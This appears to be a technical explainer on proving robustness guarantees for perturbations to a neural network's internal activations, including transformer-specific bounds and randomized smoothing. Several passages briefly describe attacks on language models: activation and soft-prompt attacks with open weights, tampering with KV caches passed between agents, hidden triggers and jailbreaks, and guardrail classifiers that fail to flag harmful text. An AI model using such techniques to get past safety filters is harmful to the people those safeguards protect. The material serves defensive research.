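# Robustness guarantees for perturbations in activation space instead of input space

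## What a robustness guarantee for activations says

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), multiplies it by learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The vector at a given layer is the network's activation there. An image classifier, for instance, turns pixels into a series of activations and finally into one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most robustness research is about how far an adversary can change the pixels before the prediction changes. One can also change an activation directly and leave the pixels alone. A robustness guarantee for activations is a proof that some property of the output stays the same for every such change within stated limits.

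A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for each token position at each layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as updating a vector at each position, and calls these vectors the residual stream. Each vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token. Attention layers move information between positions, and small feed-forward networks process each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their results back to it, so the stream that enters layer 10 is the embedding plus everything the first nine layers have added. A vector added at that point also reaches all the later layers, unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the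 stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

The vectors have hundreds of numbers per position in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still like because analysing it takes little compute, has 12 blocks and 768 numbers per position, according to *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026).

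### The claim in full

Pick a layer and cut the network there. Call the first half f, the encoder, and the second half g, the remainder. The encoder maps the input x to the activation h = f(x), and the remainder maps h to the output g(h). Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use this notation, and Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, makes the same cut under other names. A latent perturbation is a vector d that someone or something adds to h, so that the remainder receives h + d. Write D for the perturbation set, meaning all the changes that the claim covers, and P for the property of the output that should survive. The guarantee is then:

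P(g(h + d)) = P(g(h)) for every d in D.

Ordinary robustness to changed inputs is the special case in which the cut lies before the first layer and f is the identity. The statement is also local, meaning that it concerns the activation h from one input, and a network may satisfy it for that input but not for another. Researchers therefore usually report the share of test inputs for which they could prove it.

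For example, let h = (3, 1), and suppose the remainder returns its input unchanged, so that the two numbers are the scores of two classes. The first class wins by a margin of 2. A perturbation d = (d₁, d₂) changes the margin to 2 + d₁ − d₂. Let ‖d‖ be the Euclidean (L2) length of d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d₂ − d₁ is at most √2‖d‖, so the first class stays ahead as long as ‖d‖ is less than 2/√2, about 1.41. This is the largest radius that works, because d = (−1, 1) has exactly this length and ties the scores at (2, 2), and any longer perturbation in the same direction makes the second class win.

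So 1.41 is the exact radius. It matches the general formula for a two-class linear classifier, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, with w = (1, −1) and b = 0. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) gives this formula as a case where the radius is both sound (nothing inside it changes the prediction) and complete (something just beyond it does). For real networks, g is a long nonlinear computation with no such formula, so we have to use bounds instead. The simplest bounds divide the margin by a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which g can stretch a distance.

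### Choices that fix the meaning of a radius

A radius means very little unless the norm is stated, because the same activation can have a different radius under each norm. In the toy case, if each number may move by at most r (the L∞ norm), both scores can move towards each other at once, and the exact radius drops to 1. If r instead limits the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), the radius is 2. The gap between norms widens with dimension. At a position with 768 numbers, the box of L∞ radius r contains vectors whose Euclidean length is almost 28 times r.

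One reason to prefer the L2 norm for the residual stream is that it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Ignoring normalization layers, Elhage and colleagues observe that the model would behave the same if the stream's coordinates were rotated together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it. This rotation preserves the shape of an L2 ball but tilts an L∞ box relative to the axes, so a claim about a box depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. For other kinds of disturbance, the axes matter a great deal. A hardware fault, for example, typically corrupts one stored number, so the natural perturbation set is "any change to at most k neurons".

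The absolute size of a perturbation is also a poor measure. Suppose that the toy network multiplied h by ten and the rest of the network divided it by ten again. Every output would stay the same, but the radius would grow from 1.41 to 14.1. Dividing the radius by the length of h corrects for this. In the original network that length is √10, about 3.16, so the relative radius is 45 per cent, and it stays the same after the scaling. This matters in practice because activations change in size between layers. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) points out that the norms of activations from natural text generally grow from layer to layer, so a perturbation of fixed length is a much bigger disturbance in early layers than in late ones. Even a relative radius treats all neurons alike, although some vary far more than others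 from input to input. Casper and colleagues used a distance that corrects for this when they trained models against latent perturbations, but saw no clear difference in the results.

The guarantee covers only the part of the network after the perturbed layer. If that layer is near the output, the part after it is short and easier to analyse, but the guarantee does not cover disturbances that enter earlier and grow as they pass through the network. For an early layer, the proof has to cover nearly the whole model.

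Perturbations also differ in which token positions they change. Fort perturbs the activations of only the first few tokens, whereas Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, let every position change at once, directly after the embedding. For a given radius, covering every position gives a stronger guarantee, but the radii can be tiny. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an L∞ radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest real token swap. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a small text classifier, whose certified radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. A guarantee against tiny changes at every position therefore doesn't cover a typo, which makes a large change at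 one position, and robustness to typos doesn't cover those tiny changes either.

For a model that writes text, the claim also has to specify how often the perturbation occurs, because the model runs again for each new token. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines steering as adding the same scaled vector at every position in the prompt and the generated text, so each new activation already depends on earlier steered activations before the vector is added to it. A guarantee for a single injection does not cover this. One could try to extend the guarantee token by token, since if the first new token is unchanged, the text at the second step is unchanged too. But the activations behind that text are still perturbed, and the proof for the second step has to account for all of them. A single injection can also be enough to do damage. When Finlayson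 and colleagues steered one token position in Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model refused a harmless request.

The remaining part of the guarantee is the property P, which is the predicted label for a classifier and can be the next token for one step of a language model. P is harder to define for longer outputs. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) is about tampering with training data, but its definitions also apply here. Its strictest property, stability, requires that no token change, and a weaker one requires only that a harmful phrase not appear. Stability is hard to guarantee because one changed token alters the probabilities of everything after it. It is also often unnecessary, since a model that declines a dangerous request in different words has still declined. A guarantee about refusals therefore needs a rule that classifies whole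 answers as refusals or non-refusals, and any mistakes in that rule carry over to the guarantee.

P can also concern a component inside the model rather than its final output. For example, Zhang and colleagues certify which token an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) attends to most. Earlier research had described two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small as both detecting a repeated name. Under perturbations of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified the most-attended token for one head on all 60 test prompts and for the other on only one.

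### Who or what changes an activation

Developers perturb activations on purpose when they add a steering vector at run time to make a model more or less likely to show some behavior, such as refusing. They know the vector's direction and strength in advance, and they want the steered behavior to change, so a useful guarantee for them covers the model's other behavior.

When a model's weights are public, attackers can download it and change its activations directly. A user who can only type prompts into a company's service cannot do this. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who optimize token embeddings instead of text. The perturbation set has to include the worst direction, because an attacker with the weights will look for it. But that attacker can also make perturbations larger than the guarantee covers, so a guarantee at a small radius offers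 little protection.

Some systems give outsiders access to activations by design. Fort gives two examples: models that retrieve documents and insert them as ready-made vectors, and models that place encoded images between the activations of text tokens. Whoever supplies the document or controls the retrieval can then influence activations without changing the prompt. In a newer case, AI agents send each other their internal caches (the stored attention data for the conversation so far) instead of written messages. *KVMARK* (2026) considers an adversary who intercepts such a cache and modifies it before the next agent reads it. This changes no visible text at that point, so a text filter cannot detect it. The paper proposes a fragile watermark that reveals tampering, so the receiving model does not need to be robust to it.

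Chips can perturb activations by accident when a soft error flips a bit without damaging the device. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) imitates such faults by flipping bits in activation values right after the model computes them. Even without an adversary, a single flipped bit can make a value enormous, far outside any small ball around the original value.

Casper and colleagues perturb activations during training for a different purpose, which is to protect against harmful inputs they cannot list in advance, such as hidden triggers or new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get round a model's safety training). They state that they are not considering an attacker with access to the latent space. They hope that a perturbation inside the network can stand in for an input nobody has thought of. For this use, robustness to latent perturbations matters only if it carries over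 to inputs. A model can have one kind of robustness without the other, since many perturbed activations are ones that no input produces.

### Certified radius and attack radius

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, defines the problem as finding the smallest margin between the predicted class and any other class over all permitted perturbations. If that minimum is above zero, no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. The survey covers input perturbations, but the same formulation applies to perturbations at h. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable for networks of ordinary size, so most verifiers compute a provable lower bound on the margin. The resulting certified radius is a lower bound on the true radius. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the output, and the length of the shortest one it finds, the attack radius, is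 an upper bound on the true radius.

Both bounds are easy to find for h = (3, 1). Neither score can change by more than the length of d, so the margin falls by at most twice that length. This crude argument certifies a radius of 1. An equally crude attack, which lowers only the first score, needs a perturbation just over 2 long. The true radius is 1.41, which lies between these bounds.

A failed attack does not establish a bound. At length 1.5, which is beyond the exact radius, only about one random direction in nine changes the winner, so someone who tried four or five could easily conclude that the network is safe. The problem is far worse in high dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any chosen direction, including the harmful one. Serious attacks therefore follow gradients instead of sampling noise, and an empirical claim should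 name the search method and its budget.

A failed proof is just as uninformative. Li and colleagues note that a verifier can fail to certify a prediction either because the network is fragile or because the verifier is too loose. Ataei makes the same complaint about existing verifiers for attention, which give no estimate of how loose they are. For example, of the two heads in GPT-2 small, the second was certified on only one prompt out of 60, which is weak evidence that it is fragile unless a search also finds perturbations that redirect it.

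The gap between the share of cases certified as robust and the share that survives attack can be wide. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues certified 41.1 per cent of cases, while their attack search failed to break 90.9 per cent. About half the cases therefore have neither a proof nor a counterexample. The certified cases are not proven in the strictest sense either, because beyond the first layer the method estimates one error term by sampling and multiplies it by a safety factor. Certificates from randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies, are also probabilistic, but they hold with a confidence that the user chooses beforehand.

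Comparing the two radii is also a useful test of the certificate. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports such a comparison for changes to images. Of 100 samples, 18 were excluded because they reached the search's upper limit, and for the other 82 the certified radius never exceeded the one found by optimization. The paper says this confirms that its certificates are sound, which is a bit strong. The comparison could have exposed a faulty certificate, but passing it does not prove that all the certificates are right.

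Jin and colleagues searched for adversarial examples just inside certified radii and found them, because the proofs assume exact real numbers and computers round. When they measured perturbation size in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, they succeeded on more than half of their random linear classifiers, where the formula is supposed to be exact, and on up to 15 per cent of cases for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. In the toy case, the standard double-precision value closest to √2 is slightly too large, so a program that reports it as the certified radius overstates the radius by about 10⁻¹⁶. Subtracting a small constant does not reliably fix the problem, since the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower limit through every rounding step.

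## Proving bounds from layer sensitivity and decision margins

The radius of 1.41 for the toy network came from a formula for linear classifiers. For a nonlinear remainder g, one can instead divide the margin by the Lipschitz constant L. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved that this gives a valid radius for changes to images. The proof doesn't depend on the vector being an image, so it also applies to an activation.

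### The basic certificate

Suppose the predicted class leads its nearest rival by a margin m, and a perturbation d changes the scores by a vector e. By the definition of L, ‖e‖ is at most L‖d‖. The lead over the rival changes by the difference between two entries of e, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that difference to √2‖e‖. The worst case is that the predicted class falls and the rival rises by the same amount. Putting the two steps together gives:

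new margin ≥ m − √2 · L · ‖d‖

The right-hand side is positive for every d with norm less than m / (√2 · L). All the other classes have scores at least m below the top score, so no such d can raise them above it either.

In the toy case, the remainder returns its input unchanged, so L = 1 and the certificate gives the exact radius of 1.41. The radius is exact because the same perturbation, (−1, 1), is the worst case for both steps. In a deep network, the direction that g stretches most is usually not the direction that reduces the margin most, so the certified radius is smaller than the true one.

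The factor √2 is specific to the Euclidean norm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for any p-norm, which replaces √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor is 2 for the L∞ norm and 1 for the L1 norm, which again matches the toy network's exact radii.

Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one run of the network, which produces the margin. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong prediction at h stays wrong throughout the ball.

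A large margin m indicates robustness only relative to the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies both m and L by ten, so the certified radius doesn't change. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary image classifier, a ResNet-56, around one test image, and it falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a network built to have a small Lipschitz constant, they could certify a radius of about 0.24 around the same kind of image.

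A slightly better formula applies to networks that end in a linear layer, as most classifiers do. Let wᵢ be the row of weights that produces the score of class i, and let L′ be the Lipschitz constant of the part of the remainder before that layer. Tsuzuku and colleagues show that class i cannot overtake the predicted class t as long as ‖d‖ is below the lead over i divided by L′ · ‖wₜ − wᵢ‖. This is never worse than the basic formula, and it helps most when the two rows are similar. For example, with rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the radius is exactly three times as large. With similar rows, changes to the activation mostly raise or lower both scores together, and the basic formula treats this shared movement as if it could shrink the margin.

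### Composing the bound through depth

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so researchers bound each layer and combine the bounds. The bounds multiply when one function feeds into another and add when two functions are added. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector. Common nonlinearities such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1.

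A residual block computes x + b(x), where b is the branch that adds its result to the stream. The first term has constant 1, so if the branch has constant a, the block has constant at most 1 + a. Suppose ten such blocks, each with a = 0.5, sit between the toy activation and its scores, and the margin is still 2. The bound on L is then 1.5¹⁰, about 57.7, and the certified radius falls from 1.41 to about 0.025, which is less than 1 per cent of the length of h.

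The true radius may be much larger than the proven one. Multiplying the layer constants assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation as much as it can, which requires each layer's output to line up with the direction the next layer stretches most. If one layer doubles the first number and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has constant 2 and the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The rule for residual blocks can also overestimate. If the branch returns −0.5x, the block outputs 0.5x and halves every perturbation, but the rule gives a constant of 1.5 because it uses only the size of the branch and not its sign.

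Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much of the looseness comes from this multiplication. In a small image classifier with ordinary training, the product bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Using one constant for the whole input space instead of a separate one around each image loosened the bound by only another factor of 1.13. The remaining gap between the local estimate and the smallest successful attack was a factor of 1.82. This breakdown is approximate because they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they found, but it suggests that almost all the looseness came from multiplying the layers. The median certified radius was 0.012, and the median attack radius was 0.97.

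Training can close most of this gap. Tsuzuku and colleagues added √2 · c · L to the scores of all the wrong classes during training, so the correct class had to outscore the others by enough to certify a radius of c. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, larger than the median attack radius for the ordinary network. On a 16-layer residual network that reads house numbers, the same method certified a median radius of only 0.029, and accuracy dropped from 98.3 to 96.4 per cent.

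A later layer often gets a better bound because fewer factors remain in L, while the margin is the same wherever one cuts the network. In the example above, cutting after the eighth block gives L = 1.5² = 2.25 and a radius of 0.63. With residual blocks, the certified radius never shrinks as the cut moves towards the output, since each block's factor, 1 + a, is at least 1. It can shrink when the cut moves past a plain layer with a spectral norm below 1. Because activations in language models tend to grow with depth, the radius may improve much less relative to activation size than in absolute terms.

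Building every layer with a constant of at most 1 also avoids the growing product. The usual way is to keep the weight matrices orthogonal, so that they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. The part of the network after any layer then also has a constant of at most 1, so the radius m/√2 holds for latent perturbations at every layer. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such image classifiers to between one and two billion parameters. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they improved certified accuracy by up to 8 per cent over earlier networks of this kind. Large networks can therefore have this kind of certificate if their architecture is designed for it.

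The certificate is only as reliable as the computed value of L. Programs usually estimate a spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector aligns with the direction the matrix stretches most. Brau and colleagues warn that this estimate approaches the true value from below. Stopping early therefore makes L too small and the certified radius too large. In one demonstration they describe, a flawed certifier declared 98.42 per cent of a handwritten-digit test set robust at radius 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Other methods approach the spectral norm from above, so stopping them early does not make the certified radius too large.

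### Attention and normalization

All this assumes that every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the standard attention layer doesn't have one. Attention multiplies the activations by learned matrices, then takes dot products between the resulting vector at each position and those at all positions visible to it. The softmax function turns these products into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the activations (multiplied by another matrix). The activations therefore determine both the weights and the vectors being averaged.

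*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant under any p-norm. Suppose each activation is a single number, all the learned weights are 1, and three positions have the values 0, s and −s. At the first position all the dot products are 0, so the three attention weights are equal and the output is the average, 0. As the first value rises from 0, the attention weights shift towards s, and the output initially changes at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no constant bounds this rate for all inputs.

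Limiting the size of the activations restores a Lipschitz constant, but its value depends on the limit. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that it grows with sequence length and the norm of the input. Kim and colleagues also proposed an attention layer that compares positions by squared distance instead of dot product and has a global Lipschitz constant. Their Euclidean bound on this constant still grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length.

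How the bound grows with sequence length depends on the norm. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) measures a perturbation by the root mean square (RMS) of the numbers at the worst-affected position. Averaging cannot increase this quantity, so the bound does not depend on sequence length. It still contains the term 2nB²/√k, where n is the width of the stream, k is the width of an attention head and B is the largest RMS size of an input. For a stream of 768 numbers, heads of 64 and B = 1, this term is 192 for each head, before multiplying by the norms of four weight matrices.

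Emadi derives the exact sensitivity of the softmax and finds that it depends on how evenly one can divide the attention weights into two groups. Concentrated attention therefore does not always give a better local bound. If one position has 99 per cent of the weight, the sensitivity is about 4 per cent of the maximum, but if two positions share the weight equally, it is at the maximum. In three training runs of models with 774 million parameters, the average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, yet the sensitivity stayed close to the maximum for at least half the sampled positions at every layer. Using the exact value would hardly have improved the bound for typical positions in these runs, which covered only early training.

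Transformers also contain normalization layers, commonly LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the numbers at a position, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps the input to attention bounded however large the residual stream becomes, as the attention bound requires. But it also rescales perturbations. A small perturbation shrinks about tenfold if the standard deviation is 10, and can grow tenfold if it is 0.1.

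Layer normalization is most sensitive when an activation's entries are nearly equal, because it then divides by a standard deviation close to zero. Only ε, a small constant added to prevent division by zero, limits this sensitivity. Emadi bounds the layer's Lipschitz constant by the largest learned scale divided by √ε, which is 316 for a scale of 1 and the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this by the attention bound of about 193 for a single head with unit weight norms gives roughly 61,000 for one attention block. Twelve such blocks give about 10⁵⁷, even without the feed-forward layers.

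Real activations are far from that worst case. If an activation has 768 numbers with a standard deviation of 1, a perturbation of Euclidean length up to 1 can lower the standard deviation by at most 1/√768, or about 0.036. Within that distance of the activation, LayerNorm stretches distances by a factor of at most about 1.04, rather than 316. This is a strong reason to compute bounds around each activation instead of using one constant for all of them.

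### Transformers trained to satisfy a bound

The alternative is to change the transformer until a global bound is small. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this with language models of up to 145 million parameters. They removed LayerNorm and divided the attention dot products by the head width instead of its square root, which gives attention a Lipschitz constant of 1 when its inputs have norm at most 1. In a model with N layers, they replaced the residual sum x + b(x) with the weighted average ((N − 1)/N)x + (1/N)b(x). If b has Lipschitz constant 1, so does the average, and adding layers no longer increases the bound. They also limited the norms of the weight matrices after every training step.

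On a small scale this worked well. A model with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60 per cent accuracy at predicting the next character in Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a well-known baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The results on internet text with 145 million parameters were very different:

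| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| No limit, ordinary transformer | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

With a bound of 10, the model lost almost half its accuracy. Matching the ordinary transformer required raising the weight limit to 16, which made the product of the layer sensitivities large again. The matching model also used four times as much training text.

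Text is discrete, so the embedding is the first place where one can perturb a language model by a tiny amount. These bounds are therefore already bounds on latent perturbations. However, they use the RMS norm at the worst position, so one must convert them before using them in the Euclidean formula. For a model with 768 numbers per position and about 50,000 possible tokens, the conversion multiplies the bound by about 8. A bound of 10 becomes 81, and each unit of margin certifies a radius of 0.0087. If the embedding at each position has an RMS size of 1, its length is about 28, so the radius is 0.03 per cent of that length, although every position may change by that much at once. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless in practice, because the radius would be far below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

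The high bound doesn't mean the model is fragile. Newhouse and colleagues point to its small activations, which never exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, as a sign that it operates far from the worst case. Small activations are encouraging for training stability, but they don't prove robustness. Brau and colleagues conclude in their 2026 tutorial that nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

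### Bounds computed around one activation

Interval bound propagation takes the local approach. It starts with a range for each number in the activation, such as h plus or minus r, and computes a range for every number in each later layer, up to the scores. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the method certifies the label. Verification tools usually start with a range for each pixel, but they can start at a hidden layer just as well by treating h as the input and leaving out the earlier layers.

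Ranges lose information about how numbers depend on each other. Suppose h = (3, 1) and the remainder computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and ReLU(h₁ − h₂) as the scores of two classes. The scores are 4 and 2. If each number in h can move by r, each score can move by 2r, so the interval method gives a margin of at least 2 − 4r and certifies a radius of 0.5. But as long as the ReLUs stay positive, changing h₁ moves both scores equally and doesn't affect the margin, which is 2h₂. The true radius is therefore 1. The Lipschitz formula for the L∞ norm also gives 0.5 here.

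Linear relaxation keeps track of such dependencies. CROWN, a widely used method from 2018, encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines. It then works backwards from the margin, substituting these lines layer by layer, until it has a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of the starting activation. This bound is easy to minimize over a box or a ball. In the example, both ReLUs receive only positive numbers for r up to 1, so no approximation is needed, h₁ cancels, and the method finds the exact radius of 1.

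The bounds become approximate when the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive. If its range is −1 to 3, the upper line runs from (−1, 0) to (3, 3). At an input of 0, the line gives 0.75, while the true output is 0. This error widens the ranges in the next layer, so more ReLUs there have inputs of uncertain sign, and their relaxations are looser. Attention is even harder to bound because it multiplies uncertain quantities by each other and then passes them through a softmax. Starting at a later layer helps because fewer of these approximations can accumulate.

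Bounding only the layers after the perturbation also saves computation. Interval bounds take about as much computation as two forward passes through those layers. CROWN needs a backward pass for every hidden neuron whose range must be bounded, so for K layers of n neurons the work grows roughly as K²n³. Halving the number of remaining layers therefore cuts the work to about a quarter. Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and Brau and colleagues consider even the relaxed methods too slow for near-real-time use.

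For large language models, the main obstacle in 2026 is that the bounds are too loose. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, judge that errors build up so much across attention layers that the bounds are no longer informative. Zhang and colleagues certified attention heads in GPT-2 medium, but only at very small radii and with an error term estimated by sampling. The billion-parameter networks of Hu and colleagues are image classifiers designed for certification, so they provide little evidence about existing language models.

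### Certificates for the last layers of a transformer

The final layers of a text classifier don't use attention. They are one or two dense layers applied to a single vector that summarizes the text, and bounds for so few layers can be useful. Two projects from 2026 take advantage of this.

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs text classifiers that adversarial rewording has fooled. It changes only the 768 by 768 weight matrix of the last dense layer before the classification layer. The method looks for the smallest change that gives every misclassified text a margin of at least 1 and keeps a margin of at least 0.3 on a second set of texts that the model already classifies correctly. Both requirements are nonlinear in the weights, so the method replaces them with linear approximations and solves the resulting quadratic program. It then repeats these steps from the new weights, and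 four to six rounds were enough.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on BERT and DistilBERT, two small language models from 2018 and 2019, using sentiment classification of film reviews and the task of determining whether one sentence follows from another. After repair, the models classified all the texts in their repair sets (between 47 and 108 per model) correctly. For DistilBERT on film reviews, fixing 108 mistakes raised accuracy on new adversarial texts from 22.3 to 69.0 per cent but considerably lowered accuracy on ordinary texts, from 98.2 to 91.4 per cent.

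Each repaired text also gets a certified ball around the vector that enters the modified layer. The radius is the margin divided by 2L, where L is the product of the spectral norms of the two remaining layers. The proof uses L as the Lipschitz constant of the margin, but the correct constant is √2 · L. The radii are still valid, and could be 41 per cent larger, because dividing by √2 · L would be enough. They also don't depend on the linear approximations, because Hsu and colleagues check the margin on the actual repaired network.

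The median radius on film reviews was 0.211 for DistilBERT and 0.016 for BERT. Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger repairs that BERT needed. Their measurements suggest the simpler explanation that BERT's layer had a spectral norm of 13.4 before the repairs, compared with 1.5 for DistilBERT's.

To see how conservative the certified radii are, they drew 1,000 random perturbations from larger and larger balls and recorded the radius at which the label first changed. The median was 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. They infer that the true robustness is substantially greater than the certificate. This seems right for BERT, but for DistilBERT most of the factor could come from the sampling. In 768 dimensions, the best aligned of 1,000 random directions has about 12 per cent of its length along the direction that changes the label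 soonest. If the remainder is roughly linear over these distances, random sampling would find the first change at eight or nine times the certified radius even if the certificate were exact.

The certified balls are also small compared with the changes real attacks make to the vector. Among 1,207 new adversarial film reviews, only five produced vectors within 20 times the certified radius of a repaired one, and the median distance was 37 times that radius. The improvement on new attacks therefore comes from the repair, and the certificates do not guarantee it.

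Kezins and colleagues use a different perturbation set because they want a guarantee for a whole category of text, which a small ball around one activation doesn't represent. They study guardrail classifiers, which screen the text going into or out of a language model for harmful content. To get this guarantee, they collect the final hidden vectors of many known harmful texts, draw a region around them, and ask whether the classifier would flag every point in the region.

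After this vector, the classifier only computes z = w·h + b and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function. The sigmoid always increases with z, so the lowest score in a region is at the point with the lowest z. If the region is a box, that point has the lower limit for every number with a positive weight and the upper limit for every number with a negative weight. For the toy activation (3, 1) with w = (1, −1) and b = 0, a box of plus or minus 0.5 has its lowest score at (2.5, 1.5), where z = 1 and the score is 0.73. The check is exact and takes one pass through the vector, even for a model with eight billion parameters, because it doesn't involve the transformer layers.

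Kezins and colleagues trained three guardrails, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and built the regions from 10,000 toxic texts. They rotated the boxes to fit the data closely and also tried several smaller boxes around clusters. Every configuration failed because it contained points that the classifier would let through.

Ordinary testing would have found the same problem, because some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes already had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A box that contains a misclassified text fails automatically. The boxes also fit Llama, the largest model, badly. A single box around its training vectors contained only 23 per cent of new toxic texts, so even a successful proof would not have covered most of the category.

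The second method replaces the boxes with a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions fitted to the harmful vectors. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian, so one can calculate exactly how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balances missed harm against false alarms, the result was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. With a more cautious threshold, the result rose to 100 per cent for BERT and 98 per cent for GPT-2, but there were many more false alarms.

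These percentages are exact for the fitted distributions, but they can be wrong about real texts. The Llama guardrail caught all 100 harmful texts in a separate test, although its calculated rate was only 80 per cent. One likely reason is that Kezins and colleagues had too few examples to estimate how the 4,096 numbers in Llama's vector vary together, so they treated them as independent within each distribution. The calculated rate therefore reflects both the classifier's mistakes and errors in the fitted distribution of harmful text, which can't be separated using the proof.

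## Certifying predictions by adding random noise to a hidden layer

Lipschitz and interval bounds become looser with every layer because they follow the perturbation through the network. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating g, the part of the network after the hidden layer, as a black box. It adds random noise to the activation many times and counts how often g returns each label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee for images in 2019. Their proof holds for any function that takes a vector and returns a label, so it also applies to g.

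### From votes to a radius

Choose a noise level s. Draw a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation s, add it to h, run the remainder and record the label. After many repetitions, the label with the most votes is the prediction of the smoothed model. Let p be the probability that a noisy run returns this label. The vote count doesn't reveal p exactly, but it gives a lower bound that holds with a chosen confidence. If p is above one half, no latent perturbation shorter than R changes the smoothed prediction, where

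R = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 this value is about 2.33, so with s = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.16.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives a more general formula for the radius, (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class. It reduces to the simple formula when q = 1 − p, and gives a larger radius when the other votes are spread over many classes. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, for example, the radius is three times as large.

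Smoothing a hidden layer takes less computation than smoothing the input because the encoder runs only once. If one cuts a 12-block transformer after the ninth block, 1,000 noisy runs of the last three blocks take about as much computation as 250 runs of the whole model.

### Why a short perturbation cannot flip the vote

The noisy copies of h form a cloud around it, and a perturbation d moves the whole cloud. If d is short compared with s, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes must stay the same. A label loses the most votes if the remainder of the network outputs that label only where the shifted cloud is thinner than the original, and another label where it is denser. For Gaussian noise, the boundary between these regions is flat and perpendicular to d. This worst case comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. *Should We Pay This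 Much for Robustness?* (2026) stresses that the resulting bound depends only on p, which is why smoothing works for any classifier without modification.

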